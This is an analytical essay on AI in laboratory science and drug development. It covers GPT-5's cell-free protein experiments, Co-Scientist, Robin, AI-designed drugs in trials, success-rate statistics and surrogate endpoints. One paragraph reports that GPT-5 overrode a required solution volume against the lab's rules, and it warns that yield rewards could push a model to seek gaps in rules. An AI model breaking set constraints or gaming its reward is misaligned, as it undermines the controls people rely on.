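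A skilled chemist or an ordinary optimisation program would have done some of this too. Researchers had used machine learning on cell-free mixtures for years before GPT-5. Round six also had more than twice as many mixtures as round four, and the best of a larger batch tends to be better even if nobody has learned anything. The study had no comparison group in which another method, or random choice, designed plates for the same laboratory, so it shows that GPT-5 can run a long and successful search but not that it searches better than the alternatives.

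In the first three rounds, the team also had another language model, acting as a senior scientist, criticise and score each design before it was tested. High-scoring and low-scoring designs both produced good mixtures, and costs continued to fall in rounds four and five, when the team dropped the scoring. The AI critic may have helped a little, but the laboratory results don't show it.

### Did GPT-5 get better at chemistry?

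Smith and colleagues report no training of GPT-5 during the project. The model received the measurements as files, and by the end it had far more data and better tools than at the start. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, people expanded Σ, everything around the model, while θ, the weights, apparently stayed the same. Anyone using GPT-5 for a different reaction the day after the project ended would not have benefited from the six months of work.

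The experiments improved the mixture, which Ginkgo now sells, but not the AI itself. Someone could still use the data for training, and according to the preprint, the laboratory produced enough "to support reinforcement learning". OpenAI has not said whether it has used the data this way.

A model might learn something from training on such data that it doesn't learn from reading. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, cites a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* in which models' ability to answer questions about a field did not reliably predict how well they handled laboratory work. But a model trained on nearly 150,000 measurements of one green protein might mainly learn about that protein. To learn how to run experiments in general, it would probably need many different projects, each of which could take months.

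GPT-5 once tried to override the required volume of a basic solution to make room for more ingredients, and the wells ended up with more liquid than the rules allowed. The team tightened the software check to prevent a repeat. The overfilled plate was one of only two out of 480 with serious design errors. In the other, a unit conversion mistake left only two sugars in the wells. GPT-5 was therefore generally reliable, but training a model with rewards for yield would give it more incentive to look for gaps in the rules.

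### When people run the experiments

Two systems described in *Nature* in May 2026 automate more of the thinking and less of the laboratory work. One of them, Robin, comes from FutureHouse, a research organisation led by the biologist Sam Rodriques. One group of Robin's AI agents reads the literature and proposes treatments, people carry out the experiments, and another group of agents analyses the results.

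Robin's developers applied it to dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping a layer of cells in the eye clear away debris and identified ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for other purposes. Ripasudil increased this clearing in cells, and Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment, which pointed to a gene that may be involved. *FlowSearch* (2025) reports that the project took about ten weeks and that people did all the laboratory work.

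The first version of *Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) described the system as the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a new treatment candidate. The abstract published in *Nature*, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), is more modest, claiming full automation only for proposing hypotheses and analysing data. Nobody has yet shown that the candidate, ripasudil, helps people with the disease.

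Google's Co-Scientist does more to check its own ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and enter them in a tournament. A language model compares two hypotheses at a time and picks a winner. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like those used in chess, which rises when it wins. Across 203 research questions, Co-Scientist's later hypotheses had higher ratings than its earlier ones.

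Gottweis and colleagues call Co-Scientist "self-improving", but only its hypotheses improve, and a language model judges them. The evidence from human judges is weak. On 11 questions, experts ranked Co-Scientist's answers against those of three other models and gave it an average rank of 2.36, with 1 as the best. That was the best of the four, but random ranking would give each model an average of 2.5.

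As a harder check, oncologists reviewed 30 of Co-Scientist's suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and chose five existing drugs for laboratory tests. Three slowed the growth of cancer cells in a dish. Of three further drugs that Co-Scientist labelled as new for this disease, one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for non-leukaemic cells. But two of the other three leukaemia types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug harmed the non-leukaemic cells at much lower doses than it harmed those cancers.

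Binimetinib, one of the first five drugs, halved the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar, but it had already done poorly on its own in a trial of patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in the disease, when it might work better. Gottweis and colleagues do not claim that the cell tests predict success in patients, and they list reinforcement learning from experimental results as future work.

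When people choose and run the experiments, it can be hard to agree on what the AI contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the announcement is much weaker evidence that a model can find something new, even if the enzymes work as Anthropic describes.

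Claude's designs for protein binders, molecules that stick to a chosen target, are easier to assess because the test is separate from the claim of discovery. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the designs succeeded against 14 of 15 targets in tests by two outside laboratories, though Anthropic published the results itself. The results are evidence of skill at design, but they don't show that Claude learned from the tests.

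### Systems that keep what they learn

A laboratory agent can improve without retraining if it keeps useful notes. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes an agent that controls laboratory robots and saves lessons from its physical work for later tasks. The method also helped in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent follows written instructions, so the benefit isn't limited to one laboratory procedure. This counts as self-improvement under Ren and colleagues' definition, even though the weights stay fixed.

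Closed-loop laboratories that update a model after each round of experiments existed before GPT-5, but their models are small and specialised. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes CAMEO, which looks for new inorganic materials. It keeps a statistical estimate of how a material's composition affects its structure and properties, picks the experiment that should be most informative, and updates the estimate with the result. A-Lab, Lila and Absci also use each round of results to choose or design the next round.

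These systems do learn from their own experiments, so the direct route to self-improvement already exists in a narrow form. CAMEO's estimates are useful for the materials it has studied but would not help it with leukaemia. GPT-5 can work on leukaemia immediately, but it retains nothing from the protein project. A system that combined both abilities would retrain a general model on results from its own laboratory and then do better on an unrelated scientific problem. None of the language-model studies described here did this, although a company could have tried it without publishing.

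### The queue for the laboratory

Closed loops may also produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on Co-Scientist, argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that as hypotheses become almost free to generate, the backlog will move to laboratory testing. They want AI scientists to weigh an experiment's expected value against its cost, and they propose markets in which people and AI agents would compete for laboratory time.

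Ginkgo had a small version of this backlog. GPT-5 suggested so many new ingredients that the team asked it to rank them. Staff bought the ones they could find, but nobody sold most of the enzymes on the list. GPT-5 also had to stay within procedures that Ginkgo's staff had written. Smith and colleagues set this limit so that the model would work on the chemistry instead of debugging robot instructions. The limit also meant that GPT-5 could change the recipe but not invent a different kind of experiment.

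Robots reduce the labour in each experiment but not the cost of materials, which Smith and colleagues say is most of the total cost in an automated laboratory. If a hundred copies of GPT-5 each ran a project of the same size, they would need 48,000 plates, which would take the laboratory about 34 years at the pace of the last three rounds. Ginkgo could add more robots, and a better model might need fewer plates, but it would be easier to make more copies of GPT-5 than to expand the laboratory's capacity to match.

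## How have AI-designed drugs done in patients?

Several drugs that AI helped to design have reached patients, but regulators have yet to approve one. According to *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved no AI-discovered drug by February 2026. The leading candidates were still in trials or under review that autumn. The label "AI-discovered" is loose. In some projects a model picks the protein to target, in others it designs a molecule for an already known protein, and in a few it does both.

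### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a pill from Insilico Medicine, is the best-known case in which AI did both. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs until patients struggle to breathe. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't usually stop it.

One of Insilico's models identified a protein called TNIK, which nobody had previously linked to fibrosis, according to Zuojun Xu, who leads the drug's current trial. Generative software then proposed molecules to block it. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the software built molecules that could bond to one spot on TNIK, with a water-repelling group to fill a deep pocket in the protein. It took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for formal preclinical testing, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis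 in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, gives an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years, so AI may have saved 1 to 2.5 years.

After a Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers, the drug went into a Phase IIa trial, which Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. The trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. For 12 weeks, 18 patients took 30 mg once a day, 18 took 30 mg twice a day, 18 took 60 mg once a day, and 17 took a placebo. Patients could stay on their usual medicines.

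The trial mainly tested safety. The researchers measured lung function as a secondary outcome, using forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group, with a 95% interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of 10.9 to 185.9 ml. In the placebo group it fell by an average of 20.3 ml, with an interval for the change of −116.1 to 75.6 ml.

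These intervals overlap. A rough calculation from them gives a difference of 119 ml between the two groups, with an interval of about −10 to 250 ml. The data are therefore consistent with a large benefit but don't quite rule out no benefit. Higher doses seemed to do better, as expected if the drug works, but picking the best of three doses also makes a lucky result more likely. The results on quality of life were largely inconclusive, although patients on 60 mg reported less trouble with coughing.

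A drug developed without AI has produced a similar result. GRI-0621 contains tazarotene, which doctors have prescribed for skin conditions since the 1990s. In its Phase IIa trial for the same lung disease, patients taking it ended up 99 ml ahead of those on placebo, according to HCPLive (2026). Promising early results in this disease have also been misleading before. The antibody pamrevlumab slowed the loss of lung function in a Phase II trial of 103 patients, then failed in Phase III in 2023.

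Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had taken rentosertib in a Phase III trial. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial is designed to recruit 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and compare how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks. Insilico calls it the first Phase III trial of a generative-AI drug. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as a generative-AI drug, because an article carried by Patsnap reports that Generate:Biomedicines, which uses AI to design proteins, had taken its lead programme into Phase III by the end of 2025.

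Xu expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well. Insilico named the molecule as its candidate in early 2021, so approval would come about nine years after AI finished its main part of the work.

### Drugs that failed, and one that is nearly there

Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635, a candidate drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS. The drug never got beyond an early-stage trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

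Recursion looks for drugs by using software to analyse images of cells. Its drug REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain, showed encouraging early results in Phase II. According to the software firm IntuitionLabs, Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm the early improvement. By comparison, rentosertib's patients have so far been followed for only 12 weeks.

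The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the drug company Takeda. IntuitionLabs reports that it beat an approved drug in a head-to-head Phase III trial in June 2026 and that the FDA plans to decide on it in the first quarter of 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. Its designers at Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger began around 2016 with a physics simulation method called free energy perturbation, and later combined such simulations with machine learning. They also chose a protein that researchers already had good reason to target. Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, says people didn't hear about it "because we weren't calling it AI", according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*.

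Approval of zasocitinib would show that computation can help chemists make a very good molecule for a known target. It wouldn't provide much evidence about whether AI can find the right target, a harder claim that trials of rentosertib are testing.

### What the success rates rest on

In November 2026 the business news site PYMNTS reported that 45% of drugs from "AI-native" biotechs advance from Phase II, compared with 29% across the industry, and cautioned that the clinical data were limited. An earlier report by PitchBook, which tracks private investment, also gave the 29% figure. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, PitchBook put the AI companies' success rate at 80% to 90% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II, and noted that they had completed only ten trials.

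Those numbers closely match an older study. ProMarket attributes the 80% to 90% to a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules. In that 2024 analysis, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished Phase I by the end of 2023, 21 of them successfully. They also counted ten that had finished Phase II, four of them successfully. PitchBook's 40% therefore probably comes from the same ten drugs, and the 45% may be an update with a few more.

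Analysts at the health-data company IQVIA made a separate count, checking that AI had been involved in each programme. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a Phase I success rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small companies, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI. In Phase II, the two groups' success rates were about the same.

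| Figures from | What they cover | Phase I success | Phase II success | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group | AI-discovered molecules, to the end of 2023 | 88% | 40% | 24 in Phase I, 10 in Phase II |
| PitchBook | Companies built around AI | 80–90% | 40% | 10 completed trials |
| PYMNTS | "AI-native" biotechs | – | 45% | "Limited clinical data" |
| IQVIA | Programmes at small companies with verified use of AI, latest three years | 75% | On par with similar companies | Relatively small |

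A rate of 45% could mean 9 successes in 20 trials. A standard method for small samples would give a 95% interval of about 26% to 66%, so the true rate could be below the industry's 29% or more than twice that. If AI made no difference, nine or more successes in 20 would still occur about 9% of the time. With four successes in ten, the interval is wider, from 17% to 69%. Researchers would need results from about 67 drugs to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 45% from one of 29%.

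The Phase I evidence is firmer. For 21 successes in 24, the interval is 69% to 96%, clearly above the historical norm of about half. But Phase I is mainly a safety test, and AI programmes may have started with easier cases. Roland says the largest share of IQVIA's programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. Chemists usually know more about the dangers of blocking a known target than a new one.

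Roland makes a good case that the Phase I result has value. If AI only helped ineffective drugs get through the safety tests, more of them should fail in Phase II, but IQVIA saw no drop in the Phase II pass rate. If 75% of AI drugs pass Phase I instead of 50%, and the Phase II pass rate stays the same, one and a half times as many drugs would get through Phase II for every hundred that enter trials. That would be a real gain if it holds up in a larger sample.

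All these figures also describe fairly old AI, because any drug that has finished Phase II by 2026 was designed several years earlier. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, had not given a drug to anyone when investors valued it at a reported $50 billion in late 2026. Its models may be much better than the ones behind rentosertib, but there is no patient data yet to show whether they are.

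### Why Phase II matters most

A drug has to pass every phase, so its chance of approval when it enters trials is the product of its chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of passing Phases I, II and III, and p₄ is the chance that a regulator then approves the drug. The US industry association BIO estimated these at about 52%, 29%, 58% and 91% for 2011 to 2020. Multiplied together, they give a drug entering Phase I about an 8% chance of approval.

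Phase II has the lowest success rate, so it has the most room for improvement. If every drug passed Phase II and nothing else changed, the chance of approval would rise from 8% to 27%, compared with 15% if every drug passed Phase I and 14% if every drug passed Phase III. Raising the Phase II success rate by ten percentage points would increase approvals by about a third, while the same gain in Phase I or Phase III would increase them by less than a fifth.

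PitchBook predicted that AI could raise the overall chance of success from about 8% to 18%. The same formula gives 18% with success rates of 85% for Phase I and 40% for Phase II and the other values unchanged. If PitchBook reached its figure this way, the forecast depends heavily on ten trials.

Phase II is hard because it is usually the first serious test of whether acting on the target helps patients. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI is getting better at designing keys, but most drugs that fail in trials fit their locks well and fail because they act on the wrong target.

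In Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), David Shaywitz describes more detailed modelling that he did with co-authors including Jack Scannell, known for Eroom's law. They compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success across the whole process, and found that better clinical success, especially around Phase II, had the greatest effect. Yet much AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because that is where data are plentiful. In their paper, they call the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Primack and Rychlewski write in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026) that AI-derived drugs are running into the same Phase II bottleneck as conventional ones.

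### More drugs, the same patients

If AI makes molecules cheaper to design but doesn't make targets easier to find, companies may design more drugs for the targets they already trust. Bruce Booth, a partner at the investment firm Atlas Venture who has long backed computational drug discovery, counts more than 100 programmes against each of the world's eight most popular targets and expects AI to make the crowding worse. According to a May 2025 post on his blog, LifeSciVC, more than 300 cancer programmes were aimed at PD-1 or its partner PD-L1, proteins that help tumours escape the immune system.

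The crowding of drugs onto the same targets began before AI could have caused much of it. Over two decades, the average number of drugs in development per target rose from two or three to seven or eight, according to Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers*. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) reports that the number of new targets entering testing fell from around 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024, even though early- and mid-stage venture investment had tripled over the past decade. Investors seem to have become more cautious. Their reason for caution is that a new target will probably turn out to be wrong, and cheaper molecules don't change that.

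Each of these drugs must be tested in patients. If 100 programmes aimed at the same target each ran a 200-person Phase II trial, they would need 20,000 volunteers with the right disease, many of whom could join only one trial. Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI company Bioptimus, says in Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value* that trials already struggle to find enough patients and that faster discovery will produce more candidates than they can handle.

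Better drug candidates would yield more approvals from the same number of trials. At historical rates, it takes about 6.5 Phase II trials to produce one approved drug. If 45% of drugs passed Phase II and later success rates stayed the same, it would take about 4.2, so testing on the same number of patients could produce about 50% more approvals. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, hopes for an improvement of about this size. He thinks that within a decade AI could raise the share of drugs that win approval from 8% to 12% and cut development from 12 years to eight. In Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a biotech investor accepts that the rising cost of trials is the main reason drugs have become so expensive to develop, but still expects AI to produce more and better medicines.

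AI might also keep weak drugs out of trials. The Danish start-up BioinvestGPT simulates trials on virtual patients, and in July 2026 it gave Reuters its predictions for several trials whose results were not yet known. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that five of the first six were right, including the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug that Novartis had expected to earn $5 billion a year at its peak. The wrong prediction was for another Novartis drug, pelacarsen, which lowers a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood but did not reduce the risk of a major heart attack or stroke. Coin tosses would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, so this is only a promising start.

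Higher success rates would only partly answer Booth. The fiftieth drug against PD-1 has a better chance of working than the first drug against an unknown protein, so companies could raise their success rate by copying each other more, while doing less for patients who have no treatment. BioCentury's *If AI Becomes Table Stakes, Where Is the Differentiation?* (2026) leaves open whether shared design tools will encourage companies to explore new targets or speed up the race to the same ones. The figures on new targets so far fit the second outcome better, but they stop in 2024.

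### What a trial teaches a model

Crowding trials around a few well-known targets also limits what AI could learn. Another trial of a drug against one of these targets mostly confirms what people already know, while a trial against a new target tests an idea about the disease. A model would learn far more biology from a hundred trials on a hundred different targets than from a hundred trials of PD-1 drugs.

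Even a trial of a new target provides very little information by machine learning standards. If 29% of drugs pass Phase II, learning whether one passed provides about 0.87 bits, slightly less than a coin toss. Results are also slow to arrive. Insilico's models had chosen TNIK and designed the molecule by early 2021, but the lung results came out more than four years later, in June 2025. They gave anyone hoping to train a model only an average for each of four small groups, and the averages were so noisy that the best-performing dose may have had no effect.

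Trials can show more than whether a drug worked. Xu and colleagues also tested blood samples from the trial for about 3,000 proteins. Such data could show whether a drug changed the disease in the way its designers intended, which would help a model infer why it succeeded or failed. But the data come from only 71 people, and with so many proteins measured, some will appear to respond by chance.

Negative trial results often go unpublished. A 2008 study by Erick Turner and colleagues examined 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The agency considered 38 positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. A model trained on the journals would have learned that about 94% of the trials succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. US law now requires sponsors to post the results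 of many later-phase trials, but Phase I trials are exempt.

Some companies instead train their models on laboratory results, which arrive sooner than trial results. In R&D World's *Only 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials get approved*, the French firm Owkin, which also draws on data from more than 800 hospitals, describes two ways of using laboratory results. The simpler one records whether a prediction passed or failed. The more ambitious one uses reinforcement learning to change how Owkin's language model reasons about biology. Laboratory results give the model many more examples to learn from than trials could, but they teach it to predict laboratory outcomes, which are an imperfect proxy for how a drug performs in patients.

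In a study published in *Science* in September 2026, a Stanford team used AI agents to catalogue about 50,000 old trials in less than a week. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that drugs were 40% more likely to move from Phase I to Phase II, and 48% more likely to reach the market, when their target gene was active mainly in one type of cell and behaved like an on-off switch rather than a dimmer. This is a useful clue, although drugs for such targets may differ from others in ways the analysis missed.

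The agents then used only information from before January 2025 to propose a lung cancer treatment, an antibody that carries a toxic drug to cells with a protein called B7-H3. A drug company later pursued the same strategy and won a special FDA designation for it, which the team counts as independent validation. But Daiichi Sankyo had begun testing a drug of this type in patients in 2019, so the idea was already in the literature. If anything, the example supports Booth, since a system that learns from past trials can easily recommend a target that other companies are already pursuing.

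New knowledge of human biology has to come from new measurements in people. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that AI won't design much better drugs until it can train on rich human data, especially from small, early studies. Those studies are currently slow and expensive to start, so the data that would most improve the models are among the hardest to get.

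## Can clinical trials be made to teach faster?

Any AI that learns from patients has to wait for trials. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project that campaigns for more and quicker trials, both want trials to run faster. In early 2026, they disagreed about whether better drugs would speed them up.

The dispute began with Dwarkesh Patel's interview of Dario Amodei, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials would go much faster than people are used to, but "not infinitely fast", and Patel then asked him to suppose they took a year. Teslo's reply in Asimov Press attributes the one-year figure to Amodei. Patel gave that figure in the interview, but Amodei had already suggested about a year for a very effective drug in his 2024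 essay.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug with a large, obvious benefit would need a smaller study and be easier for regulators to judge. He concedes that bureaucracy also adds delay.

Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its duration. Even if everyone is confident in a drug, somebody still has to recruit perhaps 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, satisfy the regulator, keep samples cold in transit, and wait for the drug's effects and side effects to appear. She compares AI drug design to an architect's software, which can improve a floor plan but can't speed up planning permission.

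Her distinction is correct, but it doesn't fully answer Amodei, whose argument depends on how well a drug works, not on how likely it is to work. Even a drug certain to add two weeks of life would need an enormous trial.

### What a stronger drug changes

For a trial that compares the average result in two equal groups, a common rule of thumb is:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, and d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ regardless of the drug. The 16 comes from the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Doubling d cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter, so an effect of 0.2 requires 400 patients per group, 0.4 requires 100, and 0.8 requires 25.

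The time saved is smaller, because recruitment is only one part of a trial. Roughly:

T = s + N/r + f + v

The total time for a trial is the time needed to set it up, recruit the patients, follow the last patient and complete the regulator's review. Suppose set-up takes 6 months, 800 patients join at 40 a month, follow-up lasts 24 months and review takes 10. The total is 60 months. A drug twice as strong needs only 200 patients, which cuts recruitment from 20 months to 5 and the total to 45. However strong the drug is, the total can't fall below 40 months unless set-up, follow-up or review also gets shorter.

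Follow-up can also be shorter if a drug is strong enough to show its benefit early. A reader who replied to Teslo on Asimov Press imagined a trial in which every patient with a chronic disease was healthy by every measure within a few months, and argued that nobody would then insist on 15 years of studies. That is plausible for people who are already ill, but it works less well for prevention, because most people at risk of a broken hip will not break one in the next three months, with or without the drug.

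Amodei's example of the COVID-19 vaccines only partly supports his argument. The main trial of the Pfizer vaccine was quick but large, with about 43,000 participants. It could finish in months because the virus was spreading fast enough to produce 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group.

Rare harms are also no easier to detect when a drug has a strong benefit. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take the drug for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib met its effectiveness goals in a programme with more than 16,000 women, but Merck abandoned it because a later analysis showed a higher risk of stroke. A trial just large enough to prove the benefit could easily have missed that risk.

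### Trials that teach and trials that confirm

Teslo argues that trials have two purposes, in response to people who expect AI to make drugs so reliable that trials become a formality. Large Phase III trials mostly confirm whether a drug works under fixed conditions. Researchers use small early trials to learn how the drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds, and they can use the results to plan another study fairly soon.

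She thinks AI won't get close to certainty without far more data from these early trials, so even someone who expects confirmation to become a formality has a reason to speed up those trials first. The reader who imagined the miracle drug objected that an AI as capable as the best scientists would need no more data than they do, and might invent faster ways to get it, such as testing drugs on lab-grown organs. AI might invent such tests, but the organs would be another proxy to check against results from patients.

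Small trials are best at finding the strong drugs Amodei has in mind. By the rule above, a trial with 16 patients per group has a good chance of detecting an effect of one standard deviation, which is large for a medicine. Ten such trials, each testing a different target, would need 320 patients in total, far fewer than many single Phase III trials. The ten small trials would be poor at ranking drugs with modest effects.

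### Good candidates and few drugs

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. It has an unusually good animal model. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that seen in women, and the rat's response to a drug is a good predictor of a woman's response. Teslo reports that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. The animal model may not be the only reason, because nearly all the drugs work in one of two familiar ways, slowing the breakdown of bone or stimulating new growth.

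Good drug candidates don't seem to be enough to draw companies into the field. Teslo counts only two drugs in late-stage development, although more than 10 million Americans have the disease and about a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. *Proxy Praxis*, a case study from the think tank IFP that she worked on, describes one of the most advanced drugs as still in Phase II.

She blames the endpoint, because regulators have traditionally wanted proof that a drug prevents fractures. Fractures are rare even in people at high risk, so Phase III trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

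The size of such a trial depends on how many fractures it needs to record. A standard formula gives about 630 if the drug cuts the risk by a fifth. If 2% of untreated patients have a fracture each year, the trial would have to follow roughly 11,700 people for three years. A drug that halved the risk would need only about 65 fractures, or 1,450 people for three years. So Amodei's point holds here too, but large improvements are hard to achieve when the new drug has to beat existing ones that already prevent many fractures.

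A high success rate doesn't make up for the cost. A company whose trials cost $500 million and succeed 83.7% of the time spends about $600 million per success. If its trials cost $100 million and succeeded at the average rate, it would spend about $173 million per success.

Trial costs are probably not the only thing deterring companies from developing new osteoporosis drugs. According to IFP, fewer than 15% of patients who have had a fracture receive any drug for the disease. The newest drug, approved in 2019, has reached few patients because of its price, the need for injections and a warning about heart risks. A company might reasonably doubt that it could sell a better one.

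### Measuring bone density instead

A surrogate endpoint is an earlier measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, the obvious candidate is bone density, which a scan can measure. Every patient then provides a measurement, whereas in a trial that counts fractures, most patients finish without having one.

Dennis Black, a leader of the project to validate this surrogate, estimated in Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021) that a trial could follow 2,000 people for two to three years instead of 10,000 people for five years. That would cut total follow-up from 50,000 patient-years to about 5,000.

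To validate bone density as a surrogate for fractures, researchers must show that fractures fall when a drug makes bones denser, and by how much. Showing that people with denser bones have fewer fractures isn't enough. Black's project, SABRE, collected individual records from about 50 randomised trials with more than 150,000 participants. For each trial, it compared how much the drug raised bone density with how much it reduced fractures. For fractures of the spine and elsewhere, at least one measure of density had an R² above 0.65, meaning it accounted for more than 65% of the variation between trials in how well the drugs prevented fractures. Researchers often treat 0.65 as the threshold for a strong surrogate.

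SABRE took 12 years, although doctors had been measuring bone density since the 1980s and the project needed no new patients. Its academics had only about $2 million and did the work alongside their normal jobs. They spent years tracing data that had changed hands in company mergers and negotiating for permission to use it. The regulatory process then ran from 2018 until the end of 2025. AI might have sped up the analysis, but it couldn't have made drug companies release their data.

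On 19 December 2025 the FDA accepted the surrogate, measured as the change in hip bone density after 24 months, for Phase III trials in women with osteoporosis after menopause (FDA, 2025). The 24-month measure rules out the trials of less than 18 months that IFP had hoped for. The FDA says fracture trials take two to five years, so the surrogate could shorten the longest trials by up to three years but the shortest by almost nothing. It would more dependably reduce the number of patients needed.

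The same method would be much harder to apply to a new surrogate. Amodei wants a reliable biological marker of ageing, so that researchers can test drugs without waiting decades to see who lives longer. To validate one as SABRE did, they would need a set of completed trials in which drugs had lengthened people's lives by different amounts. Nobody has run these trials, which are the kind the marker is meant to replace.

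### When the surrogate improves and patients die

After a heart attack, people who have many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die. In the 1980s doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Before assigning patients to a drug or a placebo, the researchers confirmed that one of the drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats, so the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats, had already improved in every participant.

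Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking matching placebos. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, apparently because they could also trigger more dangerous heart rhythms. An AI that had learned to judge drugs by how well they suppress extra heartbeats would have rated both highly, and more heartbeat data wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

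Bone density has also been a misleading measure. In a trial around 1990, fluoride made patients' bones denser but did not reduce fractures, because it changed the mineral in the bone and made it more brittle. IFP calls this an exception, since modern drugs act through the body's own process of rebuilding bone. It also says developers must now show in animals that denser bone is stronger, a requirement that would have stopped fluoride before any human trial.

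That should catch another drug like fluoride, but SABRE's evidence comes almost entirely from drugs that work in familiar ways. If an AI found a completely new way to make bone denser, researchers would know less about how much the extra density would reduce fractures. The surrogate is therefore safer for drugs that resemble the old ones than for the new kinds that many people hope AI will find.

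Regulators accept weaker evidence for cancer treatments. Many trials measure surrogates, such as whether tumours shrink or how long they take to start growing again. According to *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism* (2023), most surrogates used in cancer trials have not been validated as predictors of survival or quality of life.

### Money follows short trials

Surrogate endpoints also affect which diseases companies study. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research by the economists Budish, Roin and Williams. In blood cancers, about 92% of FDA approvals relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with about half in solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research investment. The economists also estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%.

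Patents explain part of this. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin, so each extra year of testing leaves one less year to sell the drug without competition. Blood cancers also differ from solid tumours in other ways, such as being easy to sample with a blood draw, so the surrogates may not account for the whole gap. But Budish and colleagues found the same pattern across cancer research, with companies investing more in late-stage disease, where trials are short, than in early treatment and prevention.

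*Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* (2023) reports that 12% of blood-cancer trials used survival as their main endpoint, compared with 35% of solid-tumour trials.

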